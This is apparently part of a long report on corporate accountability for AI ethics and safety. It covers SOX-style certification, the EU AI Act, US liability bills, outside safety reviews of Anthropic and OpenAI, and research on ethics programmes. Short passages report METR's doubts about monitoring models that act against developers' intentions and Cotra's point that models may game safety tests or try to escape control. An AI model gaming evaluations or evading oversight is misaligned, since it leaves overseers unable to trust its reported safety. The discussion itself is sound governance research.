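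Cohen, Dey and Lys found in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008) that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies did less to inflate their reported profits through accounting estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay. They did more to inflate them through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. This suggests that executives became more careful about what they had to certify and moved some of the manipulation elsewhere. An AI executive who had to certify only a comparison between men and women might likewise make sure it was accurate and neglect the career changers.

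*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers and found signs that financial reporting had improved, but could not confidently attribute the improvement to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Attributing it to the act's requirement that executives sign financial reports would be even harder. The act also made auditors test large companies' internal controls and created a public body to inspect the auditors, so executives knew that outsiders would check what they had signed.

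### European duties on management

The EU's AI Act requires companies to decide who is responsible for what, but leaves most of the choice to them. Under Article 17, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must have a written quality management system covering matters such as testing, data, risk and reporting serious incidents. The quality management system must include an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for each of these areas. Smaller companies can have a simpler version.

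If the résumé company sold its ranker in Europe, Article 17 would apply, because the act classes recruitment tools as high-risk. The company would have to state who was responsible for testing and who dealt with risks found in the data, but it would not need a regulator to approve those people. For a breach, the company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small firms), but the act sets no fine for the executive responsible. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed this year to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

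Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's chapter on safety and security divides responsibility for severe, large-scale risks into four parts.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks | A risk committee of the board |
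| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | The head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer who does not also run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the measures are adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

This design is better than making a separate ethics team responsible for every problem, because the people who create a risk have to manage it and someone else checks them. The code also asks companies not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but Meta refused to sign.

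The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but it too can fine only the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models subject to the EU's rules. OpenAI also keeps a separate internal framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond the law. Keeping a separate framework is one way to avoid reducing safety to compliance, although OpenAI can revise it whenever it likes.

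### Company and personal liability in the United States

American proposals also concentrate on companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. None was law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, would let people sue developers under product liability law. A successful claim under either would normally cost the company money without requiring any particular executive to explain the launch. A California law, SB 53, similarly allows penalties against the developer of up to $1 million per violation.

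AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September that promised independent audits and board oversight, but it was voluntary. In October, Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair-supplement company Nutrafol, argued in Fortune that someone must be personally accountable for AI (Tsetis, 2026, *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*). He says executives can treat a corporate fine as just another expense, while they stand to make billions from the decisions that led to it. He points out that an executive who misstates revenue can be personally liable, but one who releases a dangerous model may not be.

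Tsetis wants consequences only for leaders who release systems they know pose serious risks, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He does not say whether the liability should be civil or criminal. His argument is more credible because he has invested in Anthropic and xAI, which the rule could hurt. But he also thinks personal liability would help AI companies win public trust, as he believes it helped Nutrafol.

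In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 after rodents contaminated food in one of the company's warehouses. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, not that he intended it or took part in it.

A rule based on what leaders know could encourage them to avoid finding out. Tsetis instead expects personal risk to make executives insist on hearing bad news early. That is more likely under a test like the British one, where executives are judged against what a reasonable person in the job would have done. Under that test, an executive who never read the responsible AI team's memo would have to explain why not.

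Senator Ron Wyden's Mind Your Own Business Act, a 2019 privacy bill, would have applied a version of the Sarbanes-Oxley rule to technology companies. Chief executives of large companies would have had to certify annual reports on data protection, with up to 20 years in prison for intentionally certifying a false one. Congress did not pass the bill. A similar certificate for AI safety would need an agreed way to test whether the statement is true, which financial accounts already have.

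### Why a named leader needs an independent forum

Naming an executive responsible for AI ethics achieves little if only people at the same company can question that executive. Some AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine their safety claims, but the developers still set most of the terms for these reviews.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently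 ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have realised.

The review shows that an outside reader with more information can reach a less reassuring conclusion than the public could. But METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says the changes it made after Anthropic's feedback did not affect its conclusions.

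METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, had better terms than the previous review and drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could tell readers if it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR can only publish that disagreement, whereas a regulator could require a named executive to explain it.

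Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that the evaluator METR is short of staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR also lacks the independence legally required of a financial auditor, since it says that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees. The objection about authority is the most serious, because METR could hire more people and adopt stricter rules on conflicts of interest, but it can't give itself the power to demand documents or fine an executive.

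Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report test scores, but the models may simply have learned in training to do well on those tests. Even a regulator with legal power would therefore struggle to say which steps were reasonable. It could still punish an executive who hid evidence or ignored a warning, because judging either does not require a precise measure of risk.

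OpenAI has introduced rules that could help identify the person who took a risk. A "safety case", as the company uses the term, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a model's risks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before the company continues certain major training runs. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, requires a model to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

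A safety case, a document in which somebody vouches for a system before it goes live, could become the AI industry's version of Abarca's assurance to the board. At OpenAI, however, the final decision stays inside the company. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The committee can question executives, but the public has no way to know whether it does.

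Outside assessors will now see more of this process. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These rules will matter because one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed this autumn says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR.

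Assessors and regulators could divide the work. The PRA had the legal power to investigate TSB, compare Abarca's assurance with the supplier's letter and fine him. If OpenAI had to send each safety case to a regulator and name the executive who approved it, METR's staff could help the regulator test the evidence. The executive would then have a personal reason to read the caveats before signing.

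## What older corporate ethics programmes achieved

Most companies have no regulator that checks what each executive signed, so they have relied on their own ethics programmes. Large American companies were building these programmes long before any of them hired a responsible AI team, so researchers have had decades to study what the programmes contained and whether they improved behaviour. Researchers have paid much less attention to who was held accountable when a programme failed.

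### Codes of ethics and what lay behind them

Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (2013), in *Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s*, first published in 1999, surveyed these programmes when many were new. In late 1994, they sent a questionnaire to 990 companies on *Fortune*'s lists of the largest American industrial and service firms, and 254 replied. Nearly all the respondents had written something about ethics, but many had done little to put it into practice.

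| What companies had | Share of companies | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A formal document covering ethics | 98% | Of the companies with policies from before 1993, 37% had revised them at most once in ten years |
| One officer responsible for ethics | 54% | More than half of these officers spent no more than a tenth of their time on it |
| A telephone line for questions and complaints | 51% | A quarter of the lines received at most one call a month for every 10,000 employees |
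| An ethics or compliance office | 30% | 55% of the offices had at most one full-time employee, not counting clerical staff |

Weaver and colleagues thought most firms had committed themselves to the cheaper and possibly more symbolic ethics measures, such as writing a code. Unusually many companies adopted codes in 1993 and 1994, perhaps because the 1991 sentencing guidelines had begun to reward compliance programmes.

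Chief executives were seldom involved. Almost half of the questionnaire respondents worked on the same floor as their chief executive, yet a fifth of all respondents said the chief executive never communicated with them about ethics. About a third of chief executives attended no meetings mainly about ethics, and 62 per cent never gave employees a live or recorded message on the subject.

About half of the companies never used outsiders to evaluate their programme. The legal department was more involved in investigating alleged violations than the auditors, human resources staff or ethics office were. Company lawyers may investigate honestly, but their duty to protect the company from liability gives them a reason to keep the findings private.

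These results support the critics' suspicion of decoupling, since they show how easily a company can adopt a policy without doing much to carry it out. They don't show that a programme narrowed accountability, because the researchers did not ask whether managers had been accountable for more before the programme existed. The researchers also did not measure whether the programmes worked, and they warned against assuming that a company with few formal measures was unethical. The companies that replied had more employees on average than those that did not, so programmes were probably less common among large firms as a whole than among those that replied.

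A related study, *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999), found that outside pressure had more influence on how much a programme covered, while managers' commitment to ethics had more influence on whether it emphasised rules or values. A government can therefore push a company to set up a broader programme, but the company's leaders largely decide what kind of programme it is.

### What employees thought the programme was for

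Paine drew on management practice to distinguish compliance programmes from integrity programmes. Treviño and colleagues (1999), in *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, tested a similar distinction, between compliance-based and values-based programmes, by surveying employees at six large American companies.

The values-based approach worked best. It depended on leaders who were committed to ethics, treated employees fairly, rewarded ethical conduct and followed the company's policies themselves. It also required concern for people outside the company. Treviño and colleagues linked effective programmes to less unethical or illegal behaviour. Employees in companies with such programmes were also more aware of ethical issues, sought advice more often and were more willing to give managers bad news or report violations.

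The most harmful factors were a programme that employees believed existed only to protect top management from blame, and a culture of unquestioning obedience and self-interest. The first finding is very close to the critics' claim, but it concerns what employees believed about their leaders. Employees usually can't see whether the board questioned the chief executive after a scandal, and their suspicion may come from something they witnessed, office rumour or a general dislike of management.

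Employees' answers also can't show whether the misconduct or the belief that the ethics programme protects executives came first. If executives keep their jobs after a scandal, employees may report more misconduct and conclude that the programme protects executives, even if it neither caused the scandal nor helped them keep their jobs. People who are unhappy at work may also give harsher answers to every question.

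What employees believe still matters because it affects what they report. If the data scientist at the résumé company thinks the responsible AI team exists to protect executives, she may keep quiet about the career gaps, and the board then won't know to ask about them. Distrust can therefore weaken a forum even if the executives would have answered its questions honestly.

A compliance programme can do some good. Weaver and Treviño (1999), in *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs*, surveyed employees of a large financial services company. Seven outcomes were associated with employees' sense that the ethics programme affirmed values, and four with their sense that it emphasised compliance. These counts do not measure how strong the associations were, and the company may have been unusual. But they give little reason to think that a company must choose between rules and values.

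Formal measures may matter most in companies where people feel pressure to act unethically. Ethical Systems' *The Ethics "Fix"* describes a 2014 study of 974 employees by Ann Tenbrunsel and colleagues. Measures such as ethics training and advice lines predicted less deception only where employees felt strong informal pressure to break ethical standards. An AI company that rewards employees for launching on time looks more like a workplace with that pressure, which supports the defenders' case for formal rules.

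Research on corruption also gives less support to values-based approaches. *Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption*, a systematic review of laboratory and field experiments, found that control and deterrence reduced corruption in government more than organisational and cultural reforms did. Experiments are better than employee surveys at showing causes, although the results varied greatly between studies. The experiments and surveys may concern different problems. An official who steals public money already knows it is wrong, so the risk of getting caught may matter more than a discussion of values. A designer who puts only the top fifth of applicants on the first screen may not realise that the choice raises an ethical question.

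### Responsibility for everyone or for someone in particular

It is hard to test whether assigning responsibility for an ethical problem works better than asking every manager to behave well, because few companies keep comparable records of the results. Employment is an exception because US law requires larger private employers to report the race and sex of their workers each year, by broad type of job.

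Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, used these reports to study 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They also asked each workplace which of seven diversity programmes it had used and when. Three of the programmes made someone responsible for progress: an affirmative action plan with yearly goals, a committee drawn from different departments, and full-time diversity staff. Two tried to change individual managers by training them or including diversity in their performance evaluations. The other two gave women and minority employees mentors or helped them build networks.

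Comparing diversity training with diversity committees and offices is close to a direct test of diffuse against assigned responsibility. Training leaves each manager to apply its lessons, as a company does when it tells every engineer to think about ethics, while a committee or diversity office has to keep checking whether anything has changed. Kalev and colleagues expected that if diversity was "everyone’s responsibility but no one’s primary responsibility", managers would neglect it in favour of production and financial targets.

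They compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a programme. They also adjusted for national changes over the years and for many other factors that changed over time, such as the workplace's size, its experience of lawsuits and the local labour supply. This method, known as fixed effects, removes the effect of company attitudes that stayed the same. Without it, if fair-minded companies set up more committees, a simple comparison between companies might credit the committees with results that came from those attitudes.

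The table shows how each programme changed the odds that a manager belonged to a particular group. The odds are the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it. "No clear change" means the result was not statistically significant.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
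| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Evaluating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

The programmes that assigned responsibility had the most consistent results, but the changes look smaller in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, the committee raised black women's share of management jobs from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent and white women's from 23.0 to 26.2 per cent.

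Employers adopted the most effective programmes less often than diversity training. By 2002, 39 per cent of the workplaces had adopted diversity training, compared with 19 per cent for committees and 11 per cent for full-time staff. Committees worked well without new employees or expensive consultants, so a cheap measure can be more than symbolic. Their success also gives some reason to doubt that steering committees make it hard to know who is accountable. Kalev and colleagues suggest that committees may work because people from different departments take responsibility for a shared goal.

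Training worked better when someone was responsible for the result. White women gained more from it in workplaces that also had a plan, committee or diversity staff. The law seems to have made a similar difference. In the years the study covers, companies with federal contracts had to follow affirmative action rules and typically made a manager responsible for compliance. At these companies, training raised the odds for white women by about 11 per cent and for black men by about 9 per cent. At companies without such contracts, it lowered the odds for white women by about 9 per cent and for black women by about 11 per cent.

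Winning a federal contract placed a legal duty on employers but did not directly increase diversity among their managers. After the government reviewed a contractor's compliance, the odds of being a manager rose by about 8 per cent for white women and for black men. After a discrimination lawsuit, they rose by about 15 per cent for white women and by smaller amounts for black women and men. In a review or lawsuit, an employer has to explain itself to an outside body that can impose consequences. These findings go against the claim that compliance always narrows accountability, and they suggest that a rule has more effect when an outsider checks whether the company has followed it.

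The weak results for evaluating managers are harder to explain, because this programme seems to make individual managers accountable, yet it was followed by a fall in black men's odds of being in management. Kalev and colleagues recorded only whether an employer had such evaluations, so a manager with a poor score might have lost a promotion or faced no consequences. The finding suggests that adding an ethical goal to a performance review isn't enough, but it doesn't refute rules like Britain's senior managers regime, under which a regulator can fine or ban an executive.

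The study was observational because employers chose their own programmes, so something else could have caused the results. For example, a new chief executive might have set up a committee and separately promoted more women. To check for this, Kalev and colleagues added indicators for the years just before each programme began, which would pick up changes already under way. The results held, and also held when the researchers included only workplaces that had adopted the programme. Another cause is still possible, but it would have to begin at about the same time as the programme.

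### Where the comparison with AI fails

Like a responsible AI team, a diversity office employs specialists to deal with a problem that other departments create. The diversity results therefore count against the strongest version of the claim that specialists relieve everyone else of responsibility. But the federal rules for contractors required the officer in charge to have "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management" to do the job. Many of the ethics workers in the AI studies lacked authority, so hiring a responsible AI team without that authority would not reproduce the same conditions.

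An employer can also count its managers every year to see whether their composition has changed. AI companies have no single measure of harm, so a committee at the résumé company would first have to choose what to count, and someone else would have to question that choice.

A company also has more control over whom it promotes than over harm from its AI product, because that harm may depend on a supplier's model and a customer's settings. People affected by AI also have less power to object. An employee who misses a promotion knows who her employer is and can often see who got the job, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that an AI system ranked the applicants. Responsible AI teams sometimes have to ask a company to delay its main product, which diversity committees rarely have to do.

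Even within employment, the study does not show whether anyone was held accountable. Federal reports count people in management, but they do not record whether anyone had to explain a promotion or lost a bonus because of one. They also group almost all managers together, so the researchers could not tell whether women and black employees reached the executive ranks. A committee could bring more women into junior management even if nobody held the executives who set promotion policy accountable.

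### Cosmetic compliance

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) argues that American law rewards compliance programmes without good evidence that they work. In areas including environmental, employment, securities and health care law, a company can reduce or avoid liability by showing that it has an "effective" compliance structure. The paper found little evidence that such structures deter misconduct and argued that many may serve largely as window dressing.

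A court can confirm that a programme exists more easily than it can tell whether the programme works, as in Edelman's account of judges. A company that gets credit either way has less reason to pay for a programme that works, especially one that would delay a sale or expose an executive.

The diversity study supports part of Krawiec's argument. A judge who treats a training course as equal to a committee gives the same credit to a much less effective programme. But the results for committees and diversity staff show that a structure inside a company can change outcomes, which Krawiec had less reason to expect from the evidence she had in 2003. Her argument is strongest where a programme's results are hard to measure, as they are for many harms from AI.

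### Whether compliance programmes reduce wrongdoing

Later research on compliance programmes has produced mixed results. *There Is No Quick Fix* (Kuiper, 2025) summarises several of the main studies. A study of 108 large corporations found no evidence that compliance programmes reduced legal violations. Another, of 999 Australian firms, found most parts of the programmes ineffective and concluded that good values and good management mattered just as much. A more favourable review by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash linked the programmes to fewer violations and better risk management, but found the effects were limited.

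Kuiper also interviewed 21 compliance officers in the Netherlands, all of whom thought that preventing misconduct took a combination of measures. They said little about how each measure would change behaviour, perhaps partly because most had trained as lawyers.

The evidence on training is no clearer. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* combined results from 25 training programmes and found a minimal effect on people's ethical perceptions, awareness or behaviour. *Outcomes of Ethics Training Programs in the Workplace* (2026), a review of 41 studies, was more positive overall, but criticised researchers for often choosing outcomes that were convenient to measure. An employee may do well on an end-of-course test and still approve a harmful product a month later. According to Kuiper, a recent study found that the effects of training faded after two years.

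These studies define programmes and misconduct too differently to yield a reliable average effect. A good compliance programme may also find violations that a bad one would miss, so a company's recorded violations could rise as its conduct improves, a problem that diversity researchers can partly avoid. Few calls to an ethics hotline might mean that employees behave well or that they don't trust whoever answers. And companies that choose to build strong programmes may already have better managers.

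Larger reviews of corporate crime focus on government measures rather than the codes and training courses that companies adopt for themselves. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) summarised 106 studies of laws, inspections, penalties and other government measures. *What Works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of studies of formal legal measures. The researchers compared their recommended approach to "responsive regulation", in which regulators begin with persuasion and move to harsher measures if it fails. They also asked for clearer definitions of corporate crime and more research on specific programmes.

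Penalties alone may deter companies less than defenders of compliance assume. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Justice Department summary of the 2014 review, reports that punitive sanctions had no significant effect on corporate crime across ten studies that compared companies at a single point in time. Such studies cannot easily separate cause from effect, because regulators punish the companies that offend most. The result is weak evidence that penalties fail, but it does not support the idea that fines alone make a compliance programme effective.

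### Less misconduct without more accountability

Nearly all of this research measures how people behave, and their behaviour can improve without anyone becoming more accountable. Suppose the résumé company installs software that blocks the release of any model that ranks women well below men. The company would stop selling models with that fault, but nobody would have to explain why it nearly sold the first one. Conversely, a regulator might question the head of product thoroughly and impose a fine, and the company could still release another harmful model a year later.

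The reviews of compliance programmes can't settle whether compliance narrows accountability. Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs* calls such programmes at least somewhat successful, but lists as an open question whether too much emphasis on compliance "crowds out" ethics. That question is the most important part of the critics' claim, and researchers can't answer it by counting violations.

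It also matters who receives a programme's findings. *Taking stock of ethics and compliance programs as anticorruption mechanisms* (Chaves and Raufflet, 2025) describes how regulators delegate some of the work of deterring corruption to companies. A company may then discover misconduct sooner than an outsider would, but its leaders may also control the investigation. In the survey by Weaver and colleagues, 72 per cent of the heads of ethics offices reported to an executive vice president or someone more senior, including 18 per cent who reported to the chief executive. This gives an ethics office enough seniority to challenge most managers. But if a complaint is about the chief executive, the office needs a way to take it to the board or a regulator.

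## What studies of responsible AI work can and cannot show

In most studies of AI companies, researchers ask the people who do the work how their companies make decisions. This is an advantage over older research on corporate ethics programmes. These accounts are more direct evidence of who has to explain a decision than a count of violations is. The number of studies has also grown a lot in the past few years. In August 2026, Deng and colleagues published a review of 161 of them, the fullest so far.

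### What 161 studies found

The review covers 161 peer-reviewed papers, published up to August 2025, in which researchers dealt directly with people who work on AI in industry. Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found no new papers. The earliest two date from 2019, and 86 appeared in 2023 and 2024.

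| Method | Papers | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Watching people at work while asking about it | 3 | Not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Not given |

Some papers used more than one method. Even so, the table shows how heavily the field depends on what people tell researchers.

Studies from before 2023 mostly describe improvised work. Many developers had never tested a model for fairness, and some found bias by accident. Later studies describe companies with regular testing procedures, specialist jobs and steering committees. Some companies have turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and internal audits. Documentation used to be voluntary, but it now counts towards some employees' performance targets. Several companies keep internal databases of harms that users have reported.

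These records could help a forum, and the changes as a whole suggest that companies have done more than publish principles.

More than 120 of the papers, about three-quarters, report that companies give responsible AI work less priority than building and releasing products. Responsible AI teams are short of staff and often have to work to the timelines of model developers or product teams, which leave time for only superficial testing. Leaders spend their hiring budgets on product development. Employees in several studies feared that their work was turning into box-ticking because they had no time to do it properly. Start-ups generally did worse than large companies.

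The two sets of findings are compatible, since a company can create a job and then give the person who holds it too little time or authority. This could be decoupling or slow progress from a very low starting point, and the review's evidence is consistent with both.

The figure of 120 counts papers that mention a problem, so it does not mean that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. A paper in which most of 50 interviewees complained counts the same as one in which a few of 12 did. Several papers may also describe the same few large employers, but readers usually cannot check this because researchers keep employers' names secret.

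Deng and colleagues cite three studies, published between 2020 and 2022, that bear more directly on the critics' claim. The studies covered fields that already had laws on privacy or discrimination, such as finance, health care and human resources, the field the résumé ranker belongs to. Companies in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement, partly to signal their commitment, but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it. These findings suggest that a legal duty may achieve little when nobody checks whether companies meet it, though there are only three studies and all predate the more organised testing of recent years.

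Emily Hadley and two colleagues proposed "algorithm review boards" in 2024, modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects. Such boards could serve as a forum inside a company, but the review also found that they are still rare, and that those that exist often lack clear authority or a place in the development process.

### Problems with the review itself

The review gives two contradictory figures for the share of papers that include participants from the United States. One is 130 of 161, or about 80 per cent, and the other is 38.42 per cent. The second is almost the same as the share given for papers with participants from Britain or the rest of Europe, so one number may have ended up in the wrong place, and neither US figure is safe to quote. Either way, the research is mostly Western, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia.

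The review's figures on interview studies can't all be right either. It reports between 12 and 55 participants per study, with an average of 27 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the sizes vary) of 25.79. With that range and average, the standard deviation could be no more than about 21. These mistakes do not undermine the general trends, which rest on a reading of the papers, but they are a reason not to rely on exact percentages.

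All nine researchers have written papers that met the review's criteria, so they were assessing a field they had helped to create. Five of them work at Microsoft Research, which is part of a company that sells AI. They may see steady improvement where an outsider would see delay. But they also reach conclusions that don't flatter a large employer. They warn that professional-looking procedures can become symbolic compliance, and they say that evaluators paid by a company are not truly independent. Their closeness to the industry probably affects what they and their colleagues have been able to study more than it affects their conclusions.

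### Who is missing from the research

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that most of the studies they review concern older kinds of machine learning that sort or predict, and few concern generative AI. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study. Most participants in the studies are engineers, user researchers and responsible AI specialists. Executives, lawyers, compliance officers and the staff who buy AI systems appear much less often.

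Studies of responsible AI work leave a serious gap in the evidence on whether accountability narrows. Critics say that executives escape accountability, but the specialists in these studies seldom attend the meetings where a board might question an executive. An ethics reviewer who has never seen the chief executive explain a launch cannot tell whether that happened elsewhere. Compliance officers know whether a legal review replaced a broader one or was added to it, but few researchers have asked them.

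Deng and colleagues' review also excludes case studies in which researchers did not work with human participants. This is sensible in a review of working practices, but it rules out papers based only on the records of official investigations. The best evidence about who was held accountable for Uber's fatal test crash or TSB's failed migration came from such investigations, whose investigators could demand documents.

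Few studies follow a company over time, and hardly any measure whether its products became less harmful. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, argue that the lack of standard measures makes progress hard to assess. Long studies are difficult to arrange but possible. The review cites fieldwork inside a company by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas. Barocas also co-wrote the review.

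### Asking again, and asking executives

Most claims that companies have improved rest on comparing people in an early study with different people in a later one, who may just be keener on ethics. The information systems scholar Emmanuelle Vaast reduced this problem by interviewing AI developers in 2020 and again in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, she interviewed the same 26 people both times, and they felt that AI ethics was now treated as more important, whatever their own experience of the work.

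The abstract of Vaast's *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (2025) reports 55 interviews in 2020 and 43 in 2023. Perhaps 26 people took part in both rounds, but this is not in the abstract.

Vaast studied moral ambivalence, the difficulty of choosing when both sides have reasonable arguments. In *Experiencing and addressing moral ambivalence when developing digital technology* (2024), the abstract of a talk on the same interviews, she describes developers whose ambivalence ranged from limited to "existential" and could change over time. Some responded by educating users or other developers, while others raised concerns or quit. She also found that some distanced themselves from the moral side of their work and others treated it as a professional or personal matter.

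An engineer's sense of responsibility can change, so someone who seems indifferent in one interview may raise an objection two years later. Ethics programmes grew between 2020 and 2023, but in the same period OpenAI released ChatGPT, newspapers wrote about AI constantly, and technology companies laid off staff. Interviewing the same people twice can't show how much each of these affected their views. The interviews also record only what developers thought of their companies, so they can't establish whether anyone had to answer for more than before.

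Jacques Bughin, a management professor and former McKinsey partner, surveyed senior executives for *Doing versus saying* (2024). Deng and colleagues report that the survey covered more than 1,000 executives in the United States and Europe. It addresses decoupling directly by separating the policies companies design from what they put into practice. Bughin found that only a small minority of large firms used responsible AI practices extensively. Social pressure was linked to designing policies, and competitive pressure to carrying them out.

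Bughin's earlier column, *Translating AI Principles Into Industry Practice* (2023), published by the Network Readiness Index, describes what may be the same survey or a related one, covering more than 1,500 companies in ten countries. About 80 per cent had started some form of trustworthy AI work. On average they used four of ten listed practices, and 2 per cent used all ten.

Bughin's result on competition complicates one defense of compliance. Gesser and colleagues expect a cautious company to lose business to its rivals unless a law binds them all. Bughin's findings suggest that rivals can also push a company towards responsible AI, and he mentions in his column companies that mainly wanted to catch up with their peers. Both could be true, since a company might copy a competitor's inexpensive testing procedure and still refuse to delay a launch by six weeks.

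Bughin reached executives, whom most researchers miss, but they have good reason to describe their companies generously. Also, none of the ten practices on his list is a forum where people must answer for their decisions. A company could use all ten without requiring the head of product to explain anything to anyone, and a company that used none might still have a board that asked difficult questions.

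### When the sponsor sells the remedy

Some of the most quotable figures on AI governance come from consultancies. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, October 2026) reports a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY, which found that 47 per cent of AI decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster.

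This evidence of decoupling is weaker than it first appears, because EY advises companies on governing AI. A finding that governance is failing helps create demand for its services, as does a finding that governance increases profits. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* promises companies greater profits and happier employees if they use AI responsibly. Bughin, who also worked with a consultancy, found no visible correlation between responsible AI practices and the financial return on AI.

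The 47 per cent figure could still be accurate, but a sponsor can choose the question, the respondents and the headline number. "Bypassed" could mean that someone skipped a form on a harmless internal tool, or that an executive released a product after reviewers had rejected it. Only the second would be strong evidence about accountability. The figure is also a share of decision-makers, not companies, and a respondent at a huge firm may know of a single case among hundreds of projects.

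BCG, another consultancy, concluded from a 2025 survey that most organisations were applying responsible AI only superficially. This conclusion is more believable because it matches much of the academic research, but BCG also has a commercial interest in it, since it sells services to fix the problem.

### Why interviews can't settle the matter

Academic researchers do not sell governance services, but they have to rely on what willing participants say about their own and their colleagues' work. Participants may forget, exaggerate or not know. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025), a survey of AI practitioners, warns that respondents may unintentionally misdescribe their organisation's practices because they go by their impressions. This is a particular problem for studying accountability, because companies often hold people accountable in private. An ethics specialist may say that nobody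 answered for a bad launch, unaware that an executive lost a bonus over it.

People can also be wrong about what they will do. *What Should I Do?* (2026), a study of guidelines for using AI in software engineering, acknowledges that developers may have endorsed guidelines they would not follow in their daily work.

Confidentiality agreements keep some evidence from researchers. Many ethics workers refused when Ali and colleagues tried to recruit them, and this problem is common. For *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), researchers managed to interview only 12 people, some of whom would not answer certain questions because of agreements with their employers. The missing answers probably concern the most serious incidents, since companies most want to keep those secret.

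Even when people do talk, readers often can't check what they say against what their organisation did. Do-Ngoc and Carmel, for example, rightly described employers and job titles only in general terms, because the field of anti-trafficking technology is small and participants would be easy to identify.

Selection could bias the results in either direction. Frustrated employees may be more willing to talk than contented ones, which would make companies look worse than they are. But companies also decide whether to give researchers access, and those with something to hide have more reason to refuse, which would make companies look better. *What Should I Do?* approached five companies besides Microsoft and GitHub, and only Pfizer agreed. There is no reason to think these biases cancel out, and a larger sample recruited the same way would have the same problem.

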